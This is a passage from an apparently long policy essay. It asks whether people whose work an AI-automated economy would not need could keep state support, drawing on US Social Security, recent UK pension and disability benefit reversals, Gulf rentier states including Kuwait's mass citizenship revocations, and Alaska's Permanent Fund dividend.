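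Her explanation is that they depend on Social Security and know it. In 1992 the poorest two-fifths of older Americans got more than 80% of their income from the programme, while the richest fifth got 18%. If dependence makes people active, poorer pensioners should do the most to defend Social Security, which would reverse the usual pattern. Campbell tested this with a 1990 survey in which pensioners reported whether, in the past five years, they had complained to an official about their payments, considered a candidate's position on Social Security when they voted, or given money to a campaign because of it. Complaining became less common as income rose. Voting and giving with Social Security in mind rose with income at first, then fell until both were less common among the rich than among people on low or moderate incomes.

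The result for complaints depends on very few people. Campbell's figures suggest that only about 14 of the 235 people over 65 who answered had complained. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Political parties contacted poor pensioners at least as often as rich ones, whereas among younger adults they mostly contacted the better off.

Pensioners also pay attention when their benefits might change. In 1981, when changes to Social Security were in the news, 81% of people over 65 said they were following the subject closely, compared with 54% of younger adults. No age group followed any other topic in the poll as closely.

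Campbell describes how this came about in *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, the opening chapter of *How Policies Make Citizens*. In the 1950s Social Security paid little and covered only some old people, and old people took less part in politics than younger adults. As the programme grew, it gave them an income, free time and a common interest that parties and lobby groups could organise them around. When politicians threatened the programme, pensioners became more active still and lawmakers backed down. Cash aid for poor families had the opposite effect. Caseworkers asked probing personal questions and seemed free to decide as they liked, so claimants came to doubt that they could influence the government. They took part in politics less than their low incomes would predict.

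Other people built much of Social Security, so old people did not win it by voting in large numbers. The programme then led them to become politically active in defending it. Campbell's evidence for this effect is fairly good, though much else changed for old people in those decades. It is harder to show that their activity keeps pensions safe. Campbell wrote that no single study had yet shown conclusively that differences in participation between groups change policy.

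### One British government, two retreats

In Britain, one Labour government tried to cut benefits for pensioners and for disabled people within eight months, and retreated on both.

The winter fuel payment is worth £200 a year to a pensioner household, or £300 if someone in it is 80 or over. Until 2024 it went to pensioners whatever their income. On 29 July 2024 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, limited it to people on Pension Credit, a means-tested top-up for poor pensioners, and a few similar benefits. The Treasury expected to save £1.4 billion in the first year and £1.5 billion in the second, according to Age UK's *Parliamentary Briefing* (2024). The number of recipients in England and Wales fell from 10.6 million to 1.3 million in one winter, according to *Winter Fuel Payment statistics for winter 2024 to 2025* (2025).

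On 9 June 2025 the government restored the Winter Fuel Payment for pensioners with a taxable income of £35,000 or less, about 9 million people. A press release, *Nine million pensioners to receive Winter Fuel Payments this winter*, put the cost at about £1.25 billion and the remaining saving at about £450 million, so ministers gave up nearly three-quarters of the original saving. About 2 million pensioners have incomes above the limit. They can opt out, or receive the payment and have the tax office take it back. A minister said in UK Parliament's *Winter Fuel Payment* (2026) that the payments go to all pensioners in England and Wales, but those above the limit don't keep the money. The limit is frozen, and LCP, a pensions consultancy, has complained that rising pensions will push more people over it.

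The poorest pensioners gained little from the reversal, because those on Pension Credit had never lost the payment. A critic quoted in Workplace Journal's *Nine million of pensioners to receive winter fuel payment under £35,000 cap* (2025) said that almost half of those who got the payment back were in the richer half of the population.

The disability cuts, announced in March 2025, affected two benefits. Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps disabled adults with extra costs, whatever their income and whether or not they work. The health element of Universal Credit is a means-tested top-up for people whose health limits their ability to work. The government planned to make PIP harder to get and to reduce the health element, while raising Universal Credit's basic rate. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) estimated that the package would save £5.3 billion a year by 2029–30. In the IFS's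 *Changes to the Universal Credit and Personal Independence Payment Bill* (2025), tighter PIP rules account for £4.5 billion of that.

More than 120 Labour MPs threatened to block the bill, as Kountcheva (2025) reports in *PIP U-turn in welfare bill*. RNIB, a charity for blind people, says over 2,800 campaigners contacted more than 98% of MPs. Ministers first promised to spare existing claimants, but this did not satisfy the rebels. On 1 July, 90 minutes before the vote, the government dropped the PIP changes altogether. According to The Independent, the bill passed its first vote by 335 to 260, with 49 Labour MPs still rebelling.

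The cut to the health element of Universal Credit went ahead. According to *The latest on the Universal Credit Bill* (2025), by the arthritis charity NRAS, people who claim from April 2026 get half the previous amount, and the government has frozen it. Some people with the most serious conditions are exempt. Citizens Advice's *Not so universal* puts the average loss for new claimants at £3,000 a year.

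| | Winter fuel payment | Disability and health benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly saving before the retreat | about £1.7 billion | £5.3 billion by 2029–30 |
| Yearly saving after it | about £0.45 billion | £0.2 billion by 2029–30 |
| Who still loses | about 2 million pensioners with incomes over £35,000 | most new claimants of the health element |
| What they lose | up to £300 a year | £3,000 a year on average |

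The cut to the health element will still take £2.1 billion a year from claimants by 2029–30. The government's net saving is close to zero only because it is spending almost as much on other changes, mainly the higher basic rate, which also goes to healthy claimants. Disabled people's allies won the bigger victory in total sums, but the people who still lose from the disability changes each lose at least ten times as much as the pensioners do, and they have less to begin with.

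The government needed neither group's labour, so economic leverage does not explain either retreat. It had a majority of 165 in the House of Commons, yet the IFS remarked that it seemed unable to reform either benefit. The government did want more disabled people to work, and promised employment support alongside the cuts. The hope of getting them into jobs was a reason to cut their benefits, as it was for American mothers on cash aid.

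The reprieve for PIP may not last. A review led by the disability minister, Stephen Timms, together with disabled people, published its final report on 24 November 2026. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Timms Review recommends overhaul of disability benefits system* (2026) says the report recommends a new assessment but would keep the cash payment. The government immediately agreed to a faster route for people with severe conditions and fewer repeat checks on people who will not get better. But Disability News Service's *Timms Review opens door to government cuts* (2026) notes that the report also requires spending to stay within existing forecasts. It cites a *Guardian* report that ministers are working on changes that would give some claimants more and others less, while many would lose PIP entirely. A separate review by Alan Milburn recommended lower benefits and stricter conditions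 for young disabled people. The government plans to publish its proposals early in 2027.

### The triple lock

Pensioners face a much gentler change, with years to prepare for it. Under a rule called the triple lock, the British state pension has risen every April since 2011 by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth or 2.5%, except in 2022, when the government left earnings out of the calculation.

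Over time the rule makes pensions grow faster than wages. Suppose prices rise by 5% and wages by 2% one year, then prices rise by 2% and wages by 5% the next. Wages and prices both end up 7.1% higher, but the pension rises by 5% each year, or 10.25% in all. The pension has grown almost 3% relative to wages, and the rule never reverses that gain.

The full new state pension is £12,548 a year. *Why the state pension should not plan to fail* (Tapper, 2026), a defence of the triple lock, says it is due to rise by another £500. *What a ratchet* (2026), by the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that studies living standards, puts the pension at about 30% of median full-time earnings and argues that this is high enough. It cites an official projection that yearly spending on the state pension will rise by £80 billion over the next 50 years, give or take £40 billion.

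The triple lock is popular, although economists have complained about its cost for years. In a May 2026 YouGov poll reported by ConservativeHome, 66% of respondents wanted to keep it and 14% did not, but opinion was more evenly split when pollsters offered specific alternatives. That summer Andy Burnham, who was about to become prime minister, promised to keep it. According to City AM's *Andy Burnham commits to triple lock despite backlash over ‘unsustainable’ policy*, the Labour government, the Conservatives and Reform UK also supported keeping it.

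In September, as prime minister, he announced a change, which the pensions minister explains in Bell (2026), *The Future of the Triple Lock*. The existing lock stays until April 2030, by which time the pension should be at a record level relative to earnings. After that it will rise each year by inflation or 2.5%, whichever is higher, or by more if needed to keep it at that record level. Bell insists this is still a triple lock, but it removes the ratchet, and he expects it to save £15 billion a year by 2040 and £50 billion by 2050, without adjusting for inflation. The autumn Budget confirmed the plan and added a tax allowance so that people with no income beyond the full new state pension will not pay income tax on it, as Actuarial Post's *Pensions in the Budget 2026* (2026) reports.

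Helen Miller, the director of the IFS, calls the change major and welcome in *How will the new triple lock work* (2026). It will save money, but no pensioner's payment will fall. The next general election is due in 2029, so pensioners will be able to vote on the change before it affects them, a chance that people who became too ill to work in April 2026 did not have.

Protecting the pension has not protected all old people equally. Bell says the number of pensioners in poverty rose by 350,000 under the Conservative governments after 2010, despite the triple lock. He also says those governments in effect paid for the triple lock by raising the pension age, which hurt poorer people most. He is a Labour minister criticising his opponents, but the IFS makes a similar point. Wealthier people tend to live longer, so they lose a smaller share of their retirement when the pension age goes up and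 collect the rising pension for more years.

### Why pensions are hard to cut

High turnout is the most familiar explanation for why pensioners keep their benefits, but it is not enough. The disability revolt worked by persuading MPs, four years before they faced an election. Group size is not enough either. Pensioners are roughly one Briton in six, and American food aid went to one person in eight, yet Congress cut it by about a fifth.

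Past contributions give pensioners a strong moral claim to their benefits. Workers pay into Social Security throughout their careers, and President Franklin Roosevelt said that this gave them a "legal, moral, and political right" to their benefits. Most of the money goes straight to people who have already retired, but the public thinks of the system as insurance. Contributions cannot explain why the government had to restore Britain's winter fuel payment, because nobody pays into it. Perhaps voters feel that people who have worked all their lives have earned whatever pensioners get.

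Universal coverage probably helps too. Social Security puts poor pensioners in the same programme as rich ones, so a politician who tries to cut it threatens the benefits of both. The British disability bill offers a rough test. By the morning of the vote, ministers had promised to protect existing claimants from both cuts. MPs still forced them to drop the cut to PIP, which people can get at any income, but let through the cut to the means-tested health element. But PIP also goes to people with jobs, while the health element goes mainly to people who are not expected to work much, so the difference may reflect the work norm. The higher basic rate may also have made the health cut easier to accept.

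None of this fully explains why workers accept the cost. *Social Security Politically Untouchable*, an article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, treats this as a puzzle. If people vote in their own interest, some politician should have built a following among those who would gain from abolishing Social Security, but none had.

Pensioners keep their benefits partly because workers expect to grow old. Suppose everyone works from 20 to 65 and dies at 83, and there are equal numbers of people at every age. Workers pay 12% of their wages, which is just enough to give every pensioner 30% of a wage. Over a lifetime each person pays in 5.4 years' wages and gets 5.4 back, so a 20-year-old breaks even. A 45-year-old has only 20 years of payments left, or 2.4 years' wages, and still expects to get 5.4. Everyone over 20 would lose if the scheme ended without refunds, so a completely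 selfish electorate would keep it.

Real schemes are more complicated than the example. Young people might do better by investing the money, and some doubt that the pension will still be there when they retire. But the example shows why so many workers can support a benefit they don't yet receive. They may also be glad that the state supports their parents, since otherwise they might have to do it themselves.

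### What displaced workers would share

If AI displaced most workers, they would be a large group with a lot of free time. Pensioners in Campbell's data reported more than 12 free hours a day, compared with five for people aged 35 to 49. Displaced workers would also depend heavily on a government payment, which in Campbell's account gives people a reason to defend it. Whether they became politically active would probably depend on how the payment was designed. American mothers on cash aid also depended on the government, but the way it treated them discouraged them from taking part in politics. A payment that arrived automatically would be more likely to encourage participation than one that required a monthly interview about job applications.

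Past contributions would help only some citizens without economic leverage. An accountant who loses her job at 55 after paying taxes for 30 years has much the same moral claim as a pensioner, but a 20-year-old who never finds a first job does not.

Displaced people would also be less sure than pensioners of support from those still in work. Nearly every worker expects to grow old, but a surgeon or an electrician may feel sure that no machine will take their job. Workers have the strongest selfish reason to vote for generous support while many of them still fear displacement. Once the vulnerable jobs have gone, the remaining workers may feel safe and see the support only as a tax they are paying.

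Governments can cut benefits more easily for future claimants than for current ones, because many future claimants don't yet know they will claim. The British government spared people who already received disability benefits and cut the health element for those who had not yet claimed it. Raising the pension age likewise takes money from people who have not retired. Most of the people whom AI may displace are in the position of future claimants today.

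### Who pays for pensions

Pensioners do little work, and workers pay for most of their pensions. A defender of the state-dependence argument could say that a pension is delayed wages. Workers accept the tax because they expect a pension in return, and a government that broke that promise would anger people whose labour it needs. Pensioners would then depend on the economic leverage of younger workers, and would lose it when machines replaced those workers.

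The triple lock is some evidence against this. A government that supported pensioners only to keep its workers happy would have had little reason to let pensions grow faster than wages, at the workers' expense. But most of the public supports the policy, including many people who are still paying for it, so the evidence is not decisive. British workers defended pensions as voters, and automation would not take away their votes. But no democracy has yet had to pay pensions without a large working population to tax, so nobody knows whether votes would be enough.

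The new British rule raises the pension in line with average earnings, or by inflation or 2.5% if either is higher. If machines produced most of the income while wages stagnated, pensioners could still buy as much as before, but their share of a growing economy would shrink unless Parliament changed the rule. They would have many allies, because most former workers would also be living on state payments. But the money would have to come from the owners of the machines, who would have no reason to expect ever to need such a payment themselves.

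## Gulf monarchies: generous support for citizens whose work is not needed

Citizens of the six Gulf monarchies (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) have little say in how their rulers spend the income from oil and gas, whereas pensioners in Britain and the United States can defend their benefits at elections. Gulf citizens also pay little tax, and foreigners do most of the work. Their governments have still supported them generously for decades, mainly by giving them well-paid jobs. A government that looked after people only for what they produced or paid would have neglected them.

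The Gulf monarchies support their citizens generously without needing their work, which is a serious problem for the state-dependence argument. But their example is not entirely reassuring, because since 2024 Kuwait has taken citizenship, and the benefits that come with it, from tens of thousands of people.

### The theory of the rentier state

Hossein Mahdavy, an Iranian economist, gave the term "rentier state" its present meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. He applied it to states that receive large payments from foreign individuals, companies or governments, as oil exporters do. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, he ended by remarking that such a state can grow without taxing its citizens, which makes its government independent of them and better able to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents.

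In 1987 Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited an influential book on the idea. Beblawi added to the definition that the state must receive the money directly and that only a few people produce it, while everyone else distributes or spends it. Luciani contrasted production states, which have to tax an economy, with allocation states, which mostly hand out money. Scholars summed up the politics as "no representation without taxation", reversing the old slogan.

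*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) distinguishes three ways in which oil money might keep people politically quiet. The first is a taxation effect, in which people who pay little tax may be less inclined to demand a say in how the government spends its money. Jill Crystal, for example, found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to the merchants. But John Waterbury objected that heavy taxes in the Middle East had historically led to revolts but not to demands for democracy.

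Under the spending effect, a government uses its oil income to buy support, which weakens the pressure for democracy. The group formation effect is less direct. A rich state can discourage or crowd out businesses and associations that do not depend on it, which are the groups most likely to demand political rights. Scholars disagree about whether governments do this on purpose. Ross also described a repression effect, which can operate alongside the other three. People in oil states may want democracy as much as people elsewhere but face better-funded police and soldiers.

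The spending effect predicts that citizens of an oil state will receive a good deal of money and little power. Drago and Laine's intelligence curse keeps the idea that a government without taxpayers has no reason to listen to its citizens, but adds that it will also stop investing in them. Gray's *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States* describes the older theory as holding both that oil income frees the state from society and that the state uses this income to buy off society's demands. These claims are in some tension, because a ruler who has to buy people off still has something to fear from them.

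### What citizens receive

Government jobs are the main way Gulf rulers share the oil money. Al-Atiqi (2013), in *Laboring Against Themselves*, explains that these jobs appeal to citizens because the hours are shorter than in private firms, pay keeps rising and the state rarely dismisses anyone. The table compares his figures for citizens in state jobs with the Economic Research Forum's more recent figures for foreign workers, from *Qatarisation*.

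| Country | Foreigners' share of the workforce | Working citizens with state jobs, around 2011–13 |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 57% | about 80% |
| Kuwait | 85% | over 80% |
| United Arab Emirates | 86% | 90% |
| Qatar | 94% | 92% |

Qatar has hardly moved its citizens out of these jobs since then. In 2023 only 17% of Qatari workers were in private or semi-private employment, and the government's target for 2030 is 20%. Unemployment among Qataris was below 0.5%. In Kuwait, subsidies and salaries take 80% of the state budget, according to Sergie (2026), in *Kuwait plans new citizenship law following crackdown*. The state also pays allowances to widows and housewives.

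In 2011 Saudi Arabia announced aid of $553 a month for unemployed citizens, and Oman announced $390, or about $18 and $13 a day. The World Bank now counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, so an unemployed Omani could share the benefit with three relatives and all four would still be above that line. These benefits are hard to reconcile with the statement in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that most Saudis and Omanis live in abject poverty.

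Migration Information Source's *As the Gulf Region Seeks a Pivot* reports that unemployment among Gulf citizens rose after the 2008 financial crisis and that some slipped into poverty, but this does not show that most are poor. The paper that claims most are poor uses Saudi Arabia and Oman to support the state-dependence argument. Once that mistake is corrected, the two countries count against the argument.

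### The workers the Gulf cannot do without

About 30 million foreigners live in the six states and make up more than half of the population. Foreign men mostly work for private companies, and foreign women mostly work in private homes. An economy like Qatar's, where 94% of workers are foreign, would stop without them. It would probably be affected less if many of its citizens stopped working, since Migration Information Source describes their government jobs as largely unproductive.

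Gulf governments nevertheless give these workers the fewest rights. Under a system called *kafala*, or sponsorship, a foreigner's right to live in the country depends on a local sponsor, usually the employer. Sponsors have held workers' passports and controlled whether they could leave the country. Workers who wanted to change jobs needed a no-objection certificate from their current employer. In 2012 Saudi men earned on average two to seven times as much as foreign men in the same category of occupation.

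Being needed does not by itself bring workers good treatment. Workers have economic leverage only if they can refuse to work and are hard to replace. Kafala makes refusal very risky, because a worker who falls out with an employer may lose the right to stay. Poorer countries steadily supply replacements. Gulf governments have also set quotas for individual nationalities, partly to keep the supply of cheap labour varied. In 2022 Saudi Arabia sent more than 100,000 Ethiopians home.

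Gulf states give the best treatment to foreigners they would struggle to replace. Several now offer long-term residence to investors, scientists and other sought-after professionals, and since 2021 the United Arab Emirates has let some of these people become citizens. This supports a narrower version of the state-dependence argument, in which people do well when the state needs them individually and they could go elsewhere.

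Low-paid workers have gained something too. Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have dropped the no-objection certificate, and Saudi Arabia has made it easier to leave the country. Foreign criticism before events such as the 2022 World Cup in Qatar contributed to these reforms, as did the governments' wish for a more flexible labour market. But the changes have done little for domestic and farm workers in most of the six states.

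The migrants are also a problem for the idea that taxation leads to representation. In 2017 Saudi Arabia quadrupled the fees it charged foreigners and their dependants. Many families had to leave, and those who stayed did not get a vote in return. Taxpayers can bargain for representation only if the government has some reason to keep them.

### Why rulers share the money

The simplest explanation for the generosity is that the Gulf states have a lot of oil and gas and few citizens. Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens and Saudi Arabia about 19 million, which helps explain why Kuwait can still offer jobs that Saudi Arabia cannot. But a small population does not explain why a ruler who can afford to be generous would choose to be. Equatorial Guinea, in Central Africa, has fewer than two million people and became a large oil exporter in the 1990s. The family of Teodoro Obiang, who had seized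 power in 1979, grew very rich while much of the population stayed poor.

Fear of unrest is a better reason, and the best evidence for it comes from 2011, when uprisings spread across the Arab world. In January the emir of Kuwait announced a grant of 1,000 dinars, about $3,600, for every citizen and free staple foods for 18 months. King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia followed in February and March with decrees worth about $130 billion, or about 30% of the country's yearly output. The decrees gave state employees a 15% raise and two extra months' salary. The sultan of Oman, facing protests, promised 50,000 new government jobs. The richer Gulf states also pledged $20 billion to help Oman and Bahrain deal with dissent.

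Much of this money went to the people who would have had to put down an uprising. The Saudi decrees created more than 60,000 law-enforcement jobs. Kuwait raised the pay of its defence and interior personnel by 70% to 100%, and Qatar more than doubled its military officers' salaries. These rulers were paying both to prevent a revolt and to keep their forces loyal if one came.

Al-Atiqi reports that Qatar raised the salaries of citizens in public jobs by 60% in 2011, though it faced no internal pressure. Its emir may have been trying to prevent unrest, but the explanation that rulers give out of fear can't be tested if handouts support it whether or not anyone is protesting. Oil also averaged more than $100 a barrel that year, so rulers had plenty to give away. In Bahrain similar benefits failed to end the crisis, which Al-Atiqi attributes to deep sectarian divisions.

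Some Kuwaitis also had economic leverage, because even a state funded by oil needs workers such as customs inspectors. After oil workers won raises of up to 66%, staff at Kuwait Airways and the customs service went on strike, and the government eventually raised public-sector pay by 25%. According to the finance minister, public wages had reached 85% of oil revenue by March 2012.

Rulers spend heavily in quiet years too, which suggests that they also want citizens to regard their rule as legitimate. Migration Information Source describes a "rentier social contract" in which citizens give allegiance in return for income, services and subsidies. This motive is hard to distinguish from fear, since a ruler who wants to seem legitimate presumably worries about what would happen if he did not. Under automation, though, a ruler who wanted only to prevent revolt could stop paying once he had enough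 machines to control the streets, while one who cared about his reputation or thought he owed his people a share might continue.

Kinship affects who receives a share of the oil wealth. Gulf states mostly grant citizenship by descent from a citizen father, and they made it harder to get as the oil money grew. The children of migrants can therefore spend their whole lives in a Gulf state without gaining a claim to its wealth. It is hard to say how much kinship adds to rulers' generosity, because all six monarchies define citizenship in much the same way.

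### Young citizens without state jobs

The arrangement has started to fail where there is less oil money per citizen. In *The end of the old social contract in the Gulf*, Hertog (2023) writes that young people in Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia have lost the effective guarantee of a government job that their parents had. Bahrain now produces barely enough oil for its own use, and the Economic Research Forum reports that Oman's oil export revenue may run out within two decades. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates can keep hiring for longer, but Hertog expects them to face similar trouble eventually.

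A young citizen who cannot get a state job has to compete with migrants who will work for much less. The kafala sponsorship system keeps migrants' wages low. This suited citizens who employed migrants and did not have to compete with them, but it now holds down the wages of other citizens' children. In *When rentier patronage breaks down*, Hertog (2025) argues that citizens without state jobs have become a new and politically important social class. He thinks the split between them and citizens with state jobs helps to explain unrest in the region since the late 2000s. Labour organisations that represent citizens without state jobs have begun to show solidarity with migrant workers.

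This is a problem for rentier theory, which did not predict that classes would form among people who all lived on the same oil income. It also shows that state support can divide people who have no economic leverage. As with the British cuts to disability benefits, people already in the system have done better than those who arrived later.

Hertog attributes the change to tight budgets and population growth, so money explains it better than any fall in the usefulness of young citizens. Their governments now want more from them. Saudi Arabia and its neighbours hope to build industries that do not depend on oil, and they have made education a priority to staff them. This investment in schools fits the state-dependence argument, but the job guarantee fits it less well, because the guarantee was strongest when governments had the least use for their citizens' work.

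### Kuwait takes citizenship back

Kuwait used to have the strongest elected parliament in the Gulf. Its members could question and censure ministers, though they could not choose the government. Emir Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah came to power in December 2023 and dissolved parliament the following February. Voters elected a new one in April 2024, but on 10 May, before it had met, he dissolved it too and suspended several articles of the constitution.

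The government had begun revoking citizenships in March. By 15 April 2026 the number had reached 71,059, or 4.6% of all citizens, according to a count of official decrees cited in New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate*. Other reports put the total at 50,000 or more. The count of decrees leaves out relatives whose citizenship depended on that of the person named. An anonymous Kuwaiti academic told the magazine that including them might bring the number to between 250,000 and 300,000, nearly a fifth of all citizens at the upper end. Revocations have continued, and Arab Times' *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals* (2026) reported another batch on 6 December 2026.

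Kuwaiti officials said at first that they were looking for people who had obtained citizenship by fraud or who illegally held a second nationality. They set up a hotline for citizens to report one another, and a new law allowed DNA tests. But New Lines Magazine found that most of those who lost their citizenship had acquired it legally. In two months the government revoked the citizenship of 31,703 women who had given up their earlier nationality to become Kuwaiti through marriage. It also revoked the citizenship of well-known singers and actors who had received it for service to the nation, and of children of Kuwaiti mothers and foreign fathers.

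Sergie reports that in February 2026 the interior minister said he also wanted the law changed to prevent abuse of the welfare benefits that come with citizenship. Governments elsewhere often give the same reason for checking claims, but they rarely respond by taking away the claimant's citizenship. One mother told New Lines Magazine that she had lived on the state allowance for widows and housewives and might now be unable to pay her rent.

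Saving money may be part of the motive, since Kuwait has run deficits over much of the past decade. But if the 71,059 people cost the state no more than average, ending all their subsidies and salaries would save less than 4% of the budget. The saving would be larger if their relatives lost benefits too. Even so, a government that cared mainly about the deficit could cut every citizen's subsidies a little, which would save more money but anger far more people.

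Political motives explain the choice of victims better. In Jadaliyya's *Denaturalization in Kuwait*, the political scientist Claire Beaugrand describes the campaign as an attempt to shrink the citizenry and reshape it around descent and loyalty. Members of parliament from families outside the old urban elite had been demanding a larger share of the oil wealth, particularly through welfare benefits. Some of those who lost their citizenship were critics of the regime, and other citizens now know that their whole family could lose its nationality if they speak out.

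Saher Sawdawi, another contributor to the discussion, thinks instead that the wives, dissidents and artists have in common only that the state once wanted them and no longer does. "Wanted" here means politically useful, so this view differs from the state-dependence argument, though the two sound similar. A foreign-born wife did not become a less productive worker in 2024. The government hardly needed the work of most citizens even before the campaign, and it took citizenship from some of them and let the others keep their benefits.

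War provides better evidence that it matters whether rulers need their citizens. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, most of the ruling elite fled. Beaugrand says Kuwaitis made the elite's return conditional on restoring the parliament that the emir had dissolved in 1986. The rulers also had to consider how Kuwait looked to the foreign governments whose armies it relied on. In the following years, the children of naturalised citizens gained full political rights, and women later won the vote. When war with Iran broke out in February 2026, the government stopped its weekly announcements of citizenship revocations. Within days of the ceasefire, it revoked the citizenship of more than 2,000 people. The pause may have had other causes, but we would expect this timing if rulers need their people most when under attack.

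Even military service did not reliably protect people. The Bidoon are stateless people in Kuwait, many from families who lived there before it had fixed borders. In 1990 they held most of the lowest-ranking posts in the army, but after Iraq invaded that year, the Kuwaiti government accused them of treason and portrayed them as frauds and parasites.

A Kuwaiti law issued in spring 2026 treats nationality decisions as acts of sovereignty, which greatly limits courts' power to review them, according to ADHRB's *Kuwait's citizenship law overhaul amid mass revocations and growing human rights concerns*. In Australia, the Robodebt scheme collapsed because claimants could get a judge to look at one unlawful debt. A Kuwaiti who loses citizenship now has much less chance of a hearing, and a victory for one person would not bind a government that can rule by decree.

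New rules in August barred naturalised citizens of Kuwait from voting. They could previously vote after 30 years, according to Semafor's *Kuwait continues to tighten citizenship rules* (2026). The Gulf Centre for Human Rights, in *Kuwait* (2026), says the ban also covers their descendants. The ban makes little practical difference for now, because there is no parliament to elect.

Kuwait's parliament had not always protected people from losing their nationality. Some members proposed giving judges power over revocations, but a campaign group defeated the proposal, and the government had already stripped several opponents of their citizenship. But nothing on the present scale happened while parliament was sitting, and its members could have questioned the interior minister in public. Citizens of the other Gulf states receive generous support without ever having had such a parliament, so generous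 support evidently does not require elections, though people may need elections to be sure of keeping it.

### Does oil cause autocracy?

The Gulf monarchies were autocracies before they were rich, so their politics may owe less to oil than rentier theory suggests. Ross tested the link between oil and autocracy in 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's score on a ten-point democracy scale with its oil exports five years earlier, controlling for income, religion, past score and several other differences. He estimated that a country with oil exports as large as Kuwait's, about 46% of national output, would score 1.6 points lower than a similar country with none.

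According to a footnote in the article, the effect of oil on democracy was no longer statistically significant under a method that relies on changes within each country. The main result therefore depended on differences between countries, and oil states may have had something else in common that made them less democratic.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the theory on these grounds in 2011. They gathered data going back to 1800 and followed 53 countries that relied on natural resources. Democracy seemed to decline as resource income grew in only eight of them. The two rose together in 19, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

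Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. First, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil before the 1970s, so most of those two centuries provide little evidence about rulers who live on it. Governments then took over the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Second, Haber and Menaldo had compared oil countries only with their own past. Those countries did become somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without much oil changed far more. The two groups had moved to democracy at almost the same rate from 1940 to 1980, but after 1980 the countries without much oil did so more than twice as often.

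The reply is convincing about the timing but leaves the size of the effect uncertain. An extra $2,618 of yearly oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about one point out of 100 if oil began to matter in 1980, but by 4.7 points if it began in 1984. A theory about governments' control of oil money gives no strong reason to prefer either year.

Smith and Waldner doubt that there is a general political resource curse. Indonesia and Mexico became democracies while they were major oil producers, and most Latin American producers did the same. They argue that any political curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They also think the small states on the peninsula's eastern shore distort the statistics, because comparisons include only states that survived. When they correct for this, they find no curse.

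Andersen and Ross mention other studies which have found that oil income helps autocracies last but has no average effect on democracies. If income from machines worked the same way, an established democracy would not become an autocracy merely because its government had stopped depending on taxes from workers. But oil-rich democracies such as Norway still need most of their citizens to work, so their experience does not show what would happen if that work were no longer needed.

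## Alaska's yearly dividend to every resident

Alaska's government, like those of the Gulf, depends mainly on oil wealth, but Alaskans elect it. The state repealed its income tax in 1980, and its largest source of general revenue is now the Alaska Permanent Fund, which it built by investing oil royalties. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) puts the fund at $91.9 billion and its latest yearly contribution at about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely. In an ordinary year, the fund pays for 50% to 60% of state operations, according to *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (Brooks, 2025). The state budget depends very little on Alaskans' wages, though private employers need their work.

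Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident a yearly Permanent Fund dividend, which is an equal share of the fund's earnings. But since 2016, the dividend has been much smaller than the formula in state law would make it.

### How the fund works

In the 1970s, Alaskan legislators quickly spent a windfall of nearly $900 million from the new North Slope oilfields. Governor Jay Hammond wanted to save part of the later income for future generations and limit wasteful spending. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least 25% of the state's royalties and some other mineral income into the Permanent Fund. The state may invest this capital, called the principal, but Alaskans would have to amend the constitution again to spend any of it.

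Investment income goes into a separate account, the earnings reserve, which legislators can spend. They are supposed to move some of it into the principal every year to make up for inflation, but that also takes a vote. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that no such transfer took place for the second year in a row. The constitution therefore protects the number of dollars in the principal but not what they can buy. The federal grant for cash aid had the same weakness, which halved its value.

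Justice Winfree (2017) sets out the 1982 law's formula for the dividend in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*. The fund's managers add up its net income over the last five years and take 21% of the total. Half of that amount goes to dividends, which the state divides equally among everyone who qualifies. Keithley's *What would the amount of the PFD have been* puts the 21% for 2016 at $2.758 billion and the half at $1.379 billion. After some deductions, each person would have received a little over $2,000.

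Children, refugees and foreigners with permanent residence all qualify for the dividend. An applicant must have lived in Alaska for at least a year, and people who spent the previous year in prison for a serious crime get nothing. Nobody has to look for work or prove that they are poor. In 2024 the state paid 624,489 people, or 84% of the population, according to figures in the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. Legislators wanted to pay long-term residents more, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that this denied newcomers equal protection.

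### The veto and the court ruling

By 2016 oil prices had collapsed and Alaska had a huge budget deficit. In May the legislature approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, as the formula required. In June Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. Legislators could have overridden him with a three-quarters majority, but they never held a vote. Each eligible Alaskan got $1,022. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker called the cut by far his most difficult decision as governor, but said it was necessary to preserve future dividends.

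State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The 1976 amendment says that the fund's income goes into the state's general account "unless otherwise provided by law". The plaintiffs argued that the dividend law did provide otherwise, so the money should move to the dividend account automatically, without a yearly vote that a governor could veto.

The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in August 2017. Alaska's constitution forbids the state to reserve revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted elected officials to weigh each programme against the others every year. The 1976 amendment made an exception for mineral income paid into the fund. The court found no sign in the amendment's wording, the legislative record or the newspapers of the time that voters had also meant to exempt the investment income drawn from the fund. It concluded that the dividend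 "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

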